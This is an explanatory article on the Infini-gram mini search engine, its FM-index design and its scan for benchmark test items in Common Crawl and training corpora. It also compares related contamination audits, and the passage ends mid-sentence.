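# Infini-gram mini and the Contamination of AI Benchmarks in Common Crawl

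## Test questions in training data, and how a web crawl can be searched for them

Infini-gram mini is a search engine that finds exact strings in very large collections of text. Hao Xu, Jiacheng Liu, Yejin Choi, Noah A. Smith and Hannaneh Hajishirzi released it in 2025 and used it to look for the test questions of 24 AI benchmarks in the kind of text that language models learn from. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items in text that a model learns from or may learn from. Most of the text they searched came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for much of their training text. The archive grows by roughly monthly releases, each called a crawl.

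Contamination matters because a benchmark score is meant to estimate how well a model would answer questions that weren't in its training data. For example, GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. A model trained on one of these problems and its answer may be able to reproduce the answer without doing the arithmetic. Its score then reflects both recall and calculation, and readers can't tell how much of each. Contamination also makes models harder to compare, since one may have been trained on more of the test than another. Researchers have used training experiments to study how much contamination raises scores in practice.

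### From the web to a model

Test items get onto the web in fairly ordinary ways. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a dissertation with a chapter on infini-gram mini, traced several matches to their source pages. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web. For example, the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are on a website that publishes the exams. Other items reached the web later. A blogger quoted a question from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as an illustration, and someone uploaded a new dataset built from GSM8K problems. A question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also appeared on a quiz site, apparently by coincidence.

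According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks soon spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, and even a benchmark with restricted access can enter a model's training data through pooled datasets or another model's output.

Before training a model on a web crawl, developers extract the text, drop duplicates and remove pages that a quality filter scores poorly. Some also decontaminate, which means removing text that overlaps with benchmarks. A test item can therefore be on the web without being in a particular filtered corpus, and it can be in that corpus without a model having learned it. Searching a raw crawl can show that an item is on the web, and searching a finished corpus can show that it is in that corpus. Infini-gram mini allows both searches, because it indexes seven raw crawls and two finished training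 corpora, the Pile (from 2020) and DCLM-baseline (filtered from many years of Common Crawl). An item in a finished corpus may still not have been used to train a given model. The developers of GPT-3, for instance, trained on only 40% of the Common Crawl documents that had passed their filter.

Evidence that a model has learned a test question has to come from the model itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes one way to get it, tried on four base models, which have had a first long round of training on text and little else. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its own answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if it was nowhere in the input and the model wrote out the complete question, with its options or context and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval,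 a set of 164 short programming problems, complete with the reference solutions. In one problem it kept the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the set.

A model could hardly do that without having trained on the test. Yet infini-gram mini found at most one of HumanEval's 164 problems largely intact in any corpus it scanned. Presumably the ERNIE model's training data included the problems from another source, such as code repositories or data collected later. Finding no test questions in a crawl is therefore weak evidence that a given model wasn't trained on them, and a match doesn't establish that the model was trained on the matching page.

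### Earlier checks

Developers were checking their own corpora well before 2025. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early attempt, for GPT-3. The model's developers first tried to clean the training text by cutting out every run of 13 words it shared with a benchmark, along with a window of 200 characters around the run. They dropped any document that this broke into more than ten pieces. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they found it, retraining was too expensive.

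So they measured the leftover overlap instead. An item counted as dirty if it shared a single run of words with the training text, and the run was 8 to 13 words long for most benchmarks. This rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. But in every overlap that the team inspected, the training text held only the source passage, without the question and answer, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer from it. A quarter of all the benchmarks came out more than 50% dirty, though many of these matches were probably false positives of the same kind.

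Later teams measured how much of an item overlaps with the training data. Google's PaLM developers called an item contaminated if 70% of its eight-word runs appeared in the training data. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) measured overlap in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A token counted as contaminated if it belonged to a matching run of more than ten tokens, with up to four mismatches allowed, and an item's score was the percentage of its tokens that were contaminated. An item was "clean" if it scored below 20% and "dirty" if it scored 80% or more. *Infini-gram mini* adopted these two cut-offs for its own scoring rule. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists further variants, including one that scores only the longest contaminated stretch.

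Meta's team also noted that scores of this type can count matching pieces of an item that are scattered over many documents, even though the model never saw the item whole. To guard against this, they repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of up to 50 tokens. The matching took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores.

Developers ran these checks on private data. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools for outsiders and applied them to ten open corpora totalling more than 35TB. Their contamination test was stricter in one respect, because it required all the input fields of a test item to appear in a single document. They checked 82 test sets and did not find 67 of them. Some of the other 15 were badly contaminated, and COPA, a causal reasoning benchmark, was present in full in the corpus RedPajama. But this part of the study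 covered only four of the ten corpora. Those four total about 11TB of text, roughly the size of one monthly crawl.

### Why exact search was expensive

Without an index, a program has to read the whole text again for each string it looks for, which is impractical with tens of terabytes of text and many thousands of strings. An index is built once and avoids this rereading, but it takes up disk space, and an index for exact search of arbitrary strings used to take up more space than the text.

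Liu compares the disk space used by the largest system of each type. A suffix automaton, a kind of graph that contains every substring, took 29 times as much space as the text it indexed, and the largest had indexed 1.3TB of text. The original infini-gram, which Liu and others released in 2024, used a suffix array that took 6 times as much space as the text, and it had indexed 12TB. Elazar and colleagues' index, which ran on the commercial search engine ElasticSearch, took about 2 times as much, and Infini-gram mini takes 0.44 times as much. At these ratios, indexing 83TB of text would take about 2,400TB of disk with the suffix automaton, 500TB with the original infini-gram, 170TB with ElasticSearch and 37TB with Infini-gram mini.

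The saving comes from a data structure called the FM-index. Ferragina and Manzini (2000), in *Full-text index in Minute space*, presented it as a compressed file that is also a search index, so the original text doesn't have to be kept as well. They tested it on files of up to 70MB. Biologists adopted it to search DNA, but the largest earlier use on ordinary language that Liu cites covered only 13.4GB.

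### The FM-index, worked through on "banana"

Put an end marker after the word, giving `banana$`, and let the marker sort before every letter. Number the positions from 0, so that the `b` is at 0 and the marker at 6. Now list every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end, in alphabetical order:

| Row | Suffix | Starts at position | Character just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `$` | 6 | `a` |
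| 1 | `a$` | 5 | `n` |
| 2 | `ana$` | 3 | `n` |
| 3 | `anana$` | 1 | `b` |
| 4 | `banana$` | 0 | `$` |
| 5 | `na$` | 4 | `a` |
| 6 | `nana$` | 2 | `a` |

The column of positions, 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, is the suffix array. It is useful because all the suffixes that begin with a given string sit next to each other. Every occurrence of "ana" in the text is the start of some suffix, and those suffixes occupy rows 2 and 3. But a plain suffix array needs about five bytes for each byte of text, and the text has to stay on disk as well.

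The last column, read downwards, is `annb$aa`. This is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the text, usually written L. (Row 4 has nothing before it, so it takes the end marker.) L is just the original characters in a different order, and the new order tends to bring identical characters together, which helps compression. It is also reversible, thanks to a rule called the last-to-first mapping:

LF(i) = C[c] + rank(c, i)

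Here c is the character in row i of L, C[c] is the number of characters in the text that sort before c, and rank(c, i) is the number of times c occurs in L above row i. For this text, C is 0 for the marker, 1 for `a`, 4 for `b` and 5 for `n`. LF maps the row of a suffix to the row of the suffix that starts one character earlier. For example, row 2 holds `ana$`, and the character before it is `n`. L has one other `n` above row 2, so LF(2) = 5 + 1 = 6, and row 6 holds `nana$`.

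This works because suffixes that start with `n` are sorted by what follows the `n`. The rows with `n` in the last column are sorted by their own suffixes, which are exactly what follows that `n`. The two orders therefore agree, so the second `n` in L belongs to the second suffix that starts with `n`. Applying LF repeatedly from row 0 spells the word backwards: a, n, a, n, a, b.

Counting uses the same arithmetic on a range of rows. A search for "ana" starts with all seven rows, written as the range from 0 up to but not including 7, and goes through the letters of the query from last to first. At each letter c, each end of the range becomes C[c] plus the number of times c occurs in L above that end.

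- For the final `a`, the ends become 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 3 = 4. Rows 1 to 3 are the suffixes that start with "a".
- For `n`, they become 5 + 0 = 5 and 5 + 2 = 7. Rows 5 and 6 start with "na".
- For the first `a`, they become 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. Rows 2 and 3 start with "ana".

The range is two rows long, so "ana" occurs twice. The search took three steps, one for each letter in the query, and would take three steps in a text of any length. It used only C and a fast way to count characters in L, without the suffix array. To make counting fast, infini-gram mini stores L in a Huffman-shaped wavelet tree, a compressed hierarchy of bit strings that gives common characters shorter codes and supports rank queries without decompressing the text.

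### What sampling costs

A count doesn't show where the matches are or what surrounds them. Finding that out requires the suffix array, but the index can store just a fraction of it. Suppose it keeps only rows 0, 3 and 6 of the table. Row 3 gives position 1 for one "ana". Row 2, for the other "ana", is missing, so the search applies LF once, which moves back one character in the text and leads to row 6. Row 6 gives position 2, so the match is at position 3.

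Infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and by Liu's account a lookup takes at most 32 such steps. To print the text around a match, the index also needs the inverse suffix array, which gives the row for a position instead of the position for a row, and it keeps every 64th entry of that array. According to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, reading starts from a stored position to the right of the wanted passage and runs backwards, so it also covers some characters outside the passage.

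Each step reads from a different part of the disk, so query time depends largely on disk speed. Sparser samples would shrink the index but slow down retrieval. Liu gives the minimum index size as 0.26 times the size of the text, with almost no samples, so the samples account for the other 0.18.

### Size, speed and cost in practice

To index a corpus, the system joins all its documents into long strings of bytes, with a separator byte that never occurs in ordinary encoded text. It splits large corpora into shards of up to 700GB, indexes each one separately and adds up the counts at query time. The collection looks like this, with sizes from the documentation page infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* and indexing times from Liu:

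| Corpus | Documents (billions) | Text (TB) | Index (TB) | Machine-days to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training set) | 0.21 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.95 | 16.7 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Crawl of January 2025 | 3.03 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 11.8 |
| Crawl of February 2025 | 2.68 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| Crawl of March 2025 | 2.74 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 13.6 |
| Crawl of April 2025 | 2.75 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
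| Crawl of May 2025 | 2.48 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| Crawl of June 2025 | 2.39 | 8.7 | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| Crawl of July 2025 | 2.42 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Adding the Pile's small validation set brings the total to 83TB of text. A single machine with 128 virtual processors and 2TB of memory would take 99 days to process it, and 137 such machines, one for each shard, would take about 19 hours. Much of the engineering went into making this feasible. The best earlier implementation, in an open-source library called SDSL, ran most of its steps on one processor thread and took 5,847 seconds and 75GB of memory on an 8.7GB test file. Infini-gram mini spreads the work over many threads and took 324 seconds and 24GB on the same file, making it 18 times faster with about a third of the memory.

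Compression makes infini-gram mini slower to query than the original infini-gram. On the Pile, Liu measured 106 milliseconds for a 10-byte query with infini-gram mini and 13 with the original. At 100 bytes, infini-gram mini took 696 milliseconds and the original still took 13. Larger corpora take longer. Counting a string of 50 bytes, about the length of the pieces in the benchmark scan, takes 1.1 seconds in the January crawl and 1.7 in DCLM-baseline. Fetching a passage of 3,000 bytes takes up to 4.5 seconds. These delays hardly matter to a person typing in queries, and the total for a scan is tolerable. A thousand questions cut into thirty pieces each would take about nine hours on the January crawl, even if the queries ran one after another. The index stays on disk during queries and needs only about 30MB of memory, so a modest machine can run them.

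A more serious restriction is that the search finds only exact matches, including capitalization. It will miss paraphrased or translated test questions, and a small change to the wording will prevent a match for every piece of a question that contains the change.

Common Crawl holds about a petabyte of text, about twelve times the amount indexed so far with Infini-gram mini. Liu estimates that indexing all of it would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. If the ratio of index size to text size stayed the same, the index would take up about 440TB of disk, compared with 6,000TB for the original infini-gram's suffix array.

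## The scan of 24 benchmarks and what the matching pages contained

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched for 24 benchmarks in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and monthly crawls from 2025. It checked only test sets. Many benchmarks also include practice questions that developers are free to train on, so finding those would be little evidence of contamination. For test sets with more than 1,000 items, it used a sample of 1,000, drawn from each subtask in proportion to its size.

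For most benchmarks, the scan searched for the question without the answer, because an answer is often a single number or letter that appears all over the web, while a question is usually long enough to identify the item. For reading tests, where the model answers questions about a passage, the scan searched for the passage.

### How the scan scores an item

The program cuts each question into pieces of 50 characters. A new piece starts at every word, so neighbouring pieces overlap heavily. The program looks up each piece in the index, and the item's score, η (eta), is the share of pieces that turn up:

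η = pieces that occur at least once in the corpus / all pieces

As in Meta's check, an item is dirty if it scores 80% or more and clean if it scores below 20%. "Infini-gram mini" calls anything in between suspicious. A benchmark's dirty rate in a corpus is the share of its checked items that are dirty.

A question of 30 words and 170 characters has about 22 pieces, because each word with its space takes up about 5.7 characters and the last full piece can start no later than character 120. If the web has an exact copy, η is 100%. If the copy has one different word in the middle, about nine of the question's pieces include the word that was changed and have no match, so η is 13/22, or 59%, and the item is only suspicious.

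The effect of changing a word depends on its position and on the length of the question. Changing the first word stops only the first piece from matching and leaves η at 95%. A 100-word question has about 92 pieces, so it stays dirty after any single-word change, while short questions drop out of the dirty group much more easily.

η depends only on whether each piece of a question occurs in the crawl, so one copy of the question counts as much as a thousand. The pieces can also come from different pages, a weakness Meta's team saw in its own score. This is probably less serious here, because neighbouring pieces share about 44 characters. Unrelated pages would therefore rarely cover 80% of a question between them, unless it consisted of stock phrases.

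### Dirty rates

The authors publish their results in a web table, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, or bulletin for short. It has columns for the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the six crawls from January to June 2025. Here are ten of the 24 benchmarks, with dirty rates in percent, first for the monthly crawls and then for the two finished corpora:

| Benchmark | Items checked | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Pile | DCLM |
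|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,000 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 1,000 | 2.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 40.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| MGSM (GSM8K in translation) | 250 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
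| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 448 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 881 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 880 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

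Ten of the 24 benchmarks exceed 10% contamination in at least one corpus. Nine stay below 2% in every corpus, including all five programming benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 40% rate means 12 contaminated problems, and each one adds 3.3 percentage points.

Some benchmarks have no matches because they are newer than the corpus. The Pile dates from 2020 and the text in DCLM-baseline ends in 2022, so neither could contain the AIME problems of 2024. Other benchmarks have matches in text that is older than the benchmark. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU released in 2024, is 5.5% dirty in the Pile, and three HLE questions from 2025 are dirty in DCLM-baseline. These questions, or text very close to them, must have been on the web before the benchmarks came out, so the matches can't be leaks from the benchmarks.

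Liu concludes that larger and newer corpora are more contaminated. Most benchmarks support this when the Pile is compared with DCLM-baseline, but the monthly crawls mostly don't show a steady rise. MMLU contamination fell from 13.5% in January to 9.2% in June. GPQA rose from four contaminated items to twelve, with a dip to three in April. Each crawl is a different sample of the web, and half a year is a short time in which to see a trend.

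Before filtering, a corpus that pools many crawls is at least as contaminated as the worst of them, because an item that is dirty in any one crawl is also dirty in the pooled corpus. Liu similarly suggests that most benchmarks are dirtier in DCLM-baseline than in the January crawl because DCLM-baseline is larger and draws on a decade of crawls.

The near-zero rates also need careful interpretation. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from the public code site GitHub, so its items are certainly on the web. Either these crawls missed most of the pages, or formatting differences prevented exact matches. LiveCodeBench has no dirty items anywhere, but Liu's detailed counts list between 167 and 274 of its 880 problems as suspicious in each 2025 crawl, compared with two in DCLM-baseline. The newer crawls seem more likely to contain parts of the actual problems than just the stock wording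 that contest problems share, though the paper didn't examine suspicious items. Stock wording should have turned up in DCLM-baseline too, unless its quality filter removed such pages.

The figures differ between versions of the paper. The first version, from June 2025, covered 46TB of text through the February crawl. Its headline contamination rate was 40.1%, for SQuAD, and its rate for GSM8K was at most 5.5%. The later version covers 83TB, and its headline rate is 74.2%, for GSM8K. It still contains some sentences from the first version, including one that describes mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K as "relatively clean at this writing".

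The later version also has internal inconsistencies. Liu's main table puts GSM8K at 5.0% in DCLM-baseline, while the bulletin has 0.4%. Liu's counts give four items in 1,000, so the bulletin is almost certainly right, and the table above uses the bulletin's figures throughout. For GSM8K in January, however, the counts give 7.6% and the bulletin has 5.0%. For MMLU in June, the counts give 12.4% dirty and 9.2% suspicious, but the bulletin lists 9.2% as dirty, so one of them probably has the columns swapped. Errors of this size don't change the overall findings, but they make differences of a few points between corpora less reliable.

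### GSM8K in May 2025

GSM8K was 0.7% dirty in April, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. By Liu's counts, another 210 items were suspicious in May, which left only 48 of the 1,000 clean. MGSM's dirty rate also jumped in May. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. The scan covered 250 MGSM items, enough for one language. If that language was English, the items were GSM8K questions, and their dirty rate should follow GSM8K's.

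The May crawl wasn't unusually large. *May 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Ortiz Suarez and Vaughan, 2025) reports 2.47 billion pages, fewer than in April. But a jump like this doesn't require a large crawl. The complete GSM8K test set, 1,319 problems with solutions, takes up less than a megabyte, and the May crawl has 9.2TB of text. One page listing most of the problems would be enough to make most of GSM8K dirty. The pages included also change from crawl to crawl. About a quarter of the addresses in May, 654 million, had never appeared in an earlier one. Most likely, the crawler fetched one long page, or a few, in May and missed them in April and June. This is an inference, because the Infini-gram mini paper doesn't report tracing the May matches.

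They did trace matches in the January crawl. Most of the dirty GSM8K items there came from a single dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Its makers had taken GSM8K problems and attached faulty solutions with wrong final answers, to test whether a model can spot the errors. The correct answers weren't on the page, so a model that memorised it would learn the questions with wrong answers, which would hardly help it on the test. The May matches might come from the same dataset, a similar one, or a copy of the test set with correct answers, and the dirty rate would be the same in each case.

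A higher page size limit at Common Crawl may have contributed to the jump. The crawler cut pages off after 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until the March 2025 crawl, when the limit rose to 5 MiB. Nagel and Vaughan report that the share of HTML pages cut short fell from 2.2% to 0.04%. A page containing a whole benchmark can be very long, so the crawler is now more likely to capture all of it. But the April crawl had the same limit and hardly any GSM8K, so the higher limit can't explain the jump by itself.

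The March figures also suggest that a few pages can largely determine these rates. GSM8K was 6.9% dirty, which would be about 90 problems in the full test set. MGSM was 35.6% dirty, or 89 of its 250 problems. If the scan used the English version of MGSM, nearly all the dirty GSM8K problems were among the 250 that MGSM reuses. A page containing part of MGSM or one stretch of the GSM8K test set would produce this pattern.

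### Passages without questions

The scan found most of the passage for 40.1% of SQuAD items in DCLM-baseline. It didn't search for SQuAD's questions, so the figure doesn't show whether they are there too, and it measures something different from GSM8K's 74.2%. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, as do those of two other reading benchmarks, QuAC and BoolQ, according to *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023).

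*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, had reported the same problem with its reading tests, which included a later edition of SQuAD. It concluded that a model "gains only background information" from such passages. In SQuAD, the model is given the passage during the test anyway, and the answer is a phrase from it.

Knowing the passage in advance may still help a little. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* measured how predictable the text of the three Wikipedia-based benchmarks was for GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA model, using other Wikipedia text for comparison. All four models showed signs of having memorised the benchmark text, though the signs were weakest in the smallest model. This is evidence that the models had learned the Wikipedia text, which is a much weaker finding than evidence that they had learned the test.

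The passages probably also explain why SQuAD's rate varies so much, from 2.7% in January to 33.0% in February and 1.5% in April. Many SQuAD questions share a passage, and many passages come from the same article, so a single article can make many items dirty at once. Wikipedia's editors have also rewritten many articles since SQuAD came out in 2016, so an exact match may depend on whether the crawler fetched an old copy from another site. CoQA, the other reading benchmark in the scan, reached 18.4% in DCLM-baseline, and that rate also refers to passages.

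### Whether the answers were there

A question on the web is more of a problem if the answer is next to it. To see how often this happens, the authors had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, sort the dirty items from three corpora. For each item, they took the 50-character piece that was rarest in the corpus and fetched one passage containing it, with 400 characters on either side. The model then compared the passage with the test item and chose one of four categories. The table shows the percentage of dirty items in each:

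| What the passage contained | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and exact answer | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question without the answer | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| False match | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The columns add up to between 96% and 99%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. The GSM8K dataset with wrong solutions presumably explains part of the larger share of unanswered questions in January.

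Very short questions can produce false matches. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from the commonsense benchmark CSQA, also appears in a list of unrelated practice sentences. The question is 28 characters long, shorter than a single piece, and the paper doesn't explain how items of that length were scored.

The sorting could be wrong in both directions. The model saw one passage per item, so it would miss an answer further down the page or on another page. Reading tests may inflate the figures, since the answer to a SQuAD question is a phrase from the passage and a copy of the passage will usually contain it. Liu's counts limit how large this second effect can be. Of the 1,737 dirty items in DCLM-baseline across all the benchmarks, 493 are from SQuAD and CoQA. Even if the model put all 493 in the top category, about 76% of the other dirty items would still have the question and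 the exact answer together, so the result for DCLM-baseline doesn't depend on the reading tests. The sorting still relies on gpt-4o-mini's judgement, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels.

### Where the copies came from

The seven matches that Liu traced to their source pages fall into four groups:

- **The benchmark took its items from the web.** Besides the AIME problems, Liu found a SWE-bench item on a site that records proposed changes to software. The page had the description of the problem but not the fix.
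- **Someone reused the benchmark.** The dataset of faulty GSM8K solutions belongs here, and online quizzes can do the same.
- **Someone quoted an item as an example.** A research paper in the Pile quotes a question from OpenbookQA, a benchmark of elementary science, about what a red-tailed hawk is likely to swoop down on. The paper gives the answer, a gecko, in a full sentence. On Hugging Face, the record of changes to a file includes an item from BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as a sample for prompting a model. A blogger's GPQA question is a further case.
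- **The same question was on an unrelated site.** This was the MMLU match. The quiz site had the correct answer too, and the options in a slightly different order.

The MMLU match may not be a coincidence. MMLU's compilers collected questions from freely available online sources, so the quiz site and the benchmark may well have a common source.

In two of the seven cases, AIME and MMLU, the page had the correct answer in the form the benchmark uses. The OpenbookQA paper had the answer in a sentence, and the other four pages didn't have it. Liu chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't indicate how common each route is.

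### The authors' conclusion and its limits

Liu calls the results a "dire evaluation crisis", arguing that benchmarks increasingly end up in training data and that scores may then overstate what models can do. Xu and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, warning that training on contaminated data "could lead to overestimating" models' capabilities.

The scan supports the cautious wording better. The evidence is strong for MMLU and ARC-Challenge because about three in ten of their questions are in a corpus that developers have prepared for training, and most of the dirty items in that corpus seem to come with the answer. GSM8K's highest rate comes from one unfiltered crawl, and nobody has reported what the matching pages contain. SQuAD's rate mainly reflects the presence of Wikipedia text. The scan found almost nothing for nine benchmarks. It didn't involve training or testing any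 model, so the rates measure exposure and don't show whether any score is inflated.

The authors acknowledge that exact, case-sensitive matching may miss altered copies, so the true rates could be higher.

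## The public bulletin, the reception, and other audits of training data

Xu and colleagues intended to keep adding to their table of dirty rates. On the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* page, they promise to check new Common Crawl releases regularly and invite anyone to add a benchmark.

To request a check, a contributor fills in a form and either uploads a file of test items or names a dataset on Hugging Face. The contributor also chooses which part of each item to search. The instructions recommend the question for question-answering tests and the passage for language-understanding tests, so a contributed reading test can show a high contamination rate because of its passages alone, as SQuAD does. The request joins a queue, and the result goes into a community table, separate from the core table of the authors' 24 benchmarks.

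In October 2026, the core table of the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* still ended at the June 2025 crawl, as it had in August. The authors also indexed the July 2025 crawl, which the infini-gram mini documentation lists as searchable, but the documentation lists no later crawl. Dirty rates can change sharply from one crawl to the next, as GSM8K's did, so the table's figures are a poor guide to later crawls.

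Readers can also run their own checks by sending strings to the public search service or downloading the indexes, which take up about 4TB for a monthly crawl. Downloading suits developers of private tests, who may not want to send their questions to someone else's server.

### The award and the first reuse

Xu and colleagues won a Best Paper award in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The University of Washington's Allen School, where Xu was an undergraduate and Liu a doctoral student, published an account of the work that mostly covers the engineering. In it, Liu says, "We almost built a Google Search without Google-level budget," and describes reviving a software library that had gone almost ten years without maintenance.

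The school says that storing an index of internet-size text with earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month. If that figure refers to the 6,000TB the original infini-gram would need for all of Common Crawl, the compressed index would cost about $37,000 a month at the same price per terabyte. The authors are from the school, so its account isn't an independent assessment.

Reuse by outsiders is better evidence that the software works. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes an index of 1.36 billion news articles from 2016 to 2026, which two colleagues there built with infini-gram mini from Common Crawl's separate news collection. They split the index into 117 shards and labelled each with its year, so one query returns a word's frequency for each year. Their public demonstration runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and very cheap computer,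 with an external hard drive. The first query after a pause takes a few seconds and later ones take milliseconds. That speed on such a small computer fits the claim that searching needs little memory. The Graz team built the index for research on news and didn't use it to look for benchmarks.

### Searching the live web instead

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, criticize exact matching for missing altered questions and search the live web instead. Their toolkit looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests. To check for contamination, it searches Google for a question and its correct answer, then uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether any result contains the item exactly or nearly exactly. A page that only has the relevant fact doesn't count.

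To validate the method, the team searched for 229 questions by hand on four search engines. The program's labels matched the human labels on 71% of them, while labeling every question contaminated would have matched 54%. When the program flagged a question, it was right 86% of the time, but the published scores imply that it found only about 56% of the questions that people had labeled contaminated. One reason is that Google gives programs only some of the results it shows people.

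The team then checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. They found 45% of the MMLU questions online, 24% of those from MMLU-Pro, and practically none from HellaSwag, a commonsense test. The highest rates in Xu and colleagues' scan are lower, at 28.4%, 16.2% and 0.1%, but fall in the same order. The matching order is reassuring because the two methods have little in common. Searching the live web should give higher rates, because a search engine covers far more than one crawl and the program accepts near matches. Balepur and colleagues also found that questions from student exams were online more often than questions written for AI benchmarks, with many on flashcard and tutoring sites.

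A live search shows only that a question is online today, and the page may not have been available to a model trained two years ago.

The BenchMarker team also tried an exact search on their 229 questions and report that it agreed with the human labels significantly less often. They used the older search engine from *Infini-gram* (2024), which searches different corpora, so this wasn't a test of infini-gram mini. They also required the whole question to appear word for word, while the 2025 scan requires only 80% of its pieces to match. The human labels recorded whether a question was anywhere online, so if a question was on a website but missing from the corpus, a correct search of the corpus counted as an error.

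### The same problem in other words

Soft contamination is training text that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data includes a function that does the same job with different code and a different description.

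The search covered about 260GB of text, made up of 1% of the data from the first round of training and all the data from the later rounds. An embedding model turned each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. For each test item, the researchers took the most similar 0.1% of the text in each of five datasets and picked 100 candidates. One Gemini model judged every pair of test item and candidate, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs the first accepted.

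They found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. By comparison, at most 1.8% of MBPP is dirty in any corpus in the bulletin. They found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around long stories, so soft contamination varies widely between benchmarks.

The MBPP result is more reliable than the CodeForces one. Both depend on finding at least one duplicate among 100 or more candidates, so even a small error rate can produce a false match for many problems. In a comparison with human labels, the first Gemini model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. The recheck should have removed many of these errors, but even with a 1% error rate, 63% of problems would get at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates if the errors were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). This hardly matters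 for MBPP, because about 40% of the sampled pairs were duplicates. For CodeForces, a safer figure is 28.4%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. The authors consider their figures lower bounds, since the first model also missed some duplicates and they did not search most of the early training data.

Standard decontamination removes hardly any of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the pairs they had confirmed:

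| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared 50-character strings) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (shared runs of 13 words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Infini-gram mini also searches for strings of 50 characters, and its scan requires most of them to match, so it would presumably miss more than nine in ten of these pairs. Filters can also miss exact copies. The researchers found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo's later training datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

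It's debatable whether semantic duplicates should count as contamination. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and someone who has learned it arguably knows how to do it. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the problem is how far the learning carries over. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark, then tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark. If the score rises on the other half but not on the related benchmark, the model has got better at the original benchmark without a wider gain in ability.

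The results were mixed:

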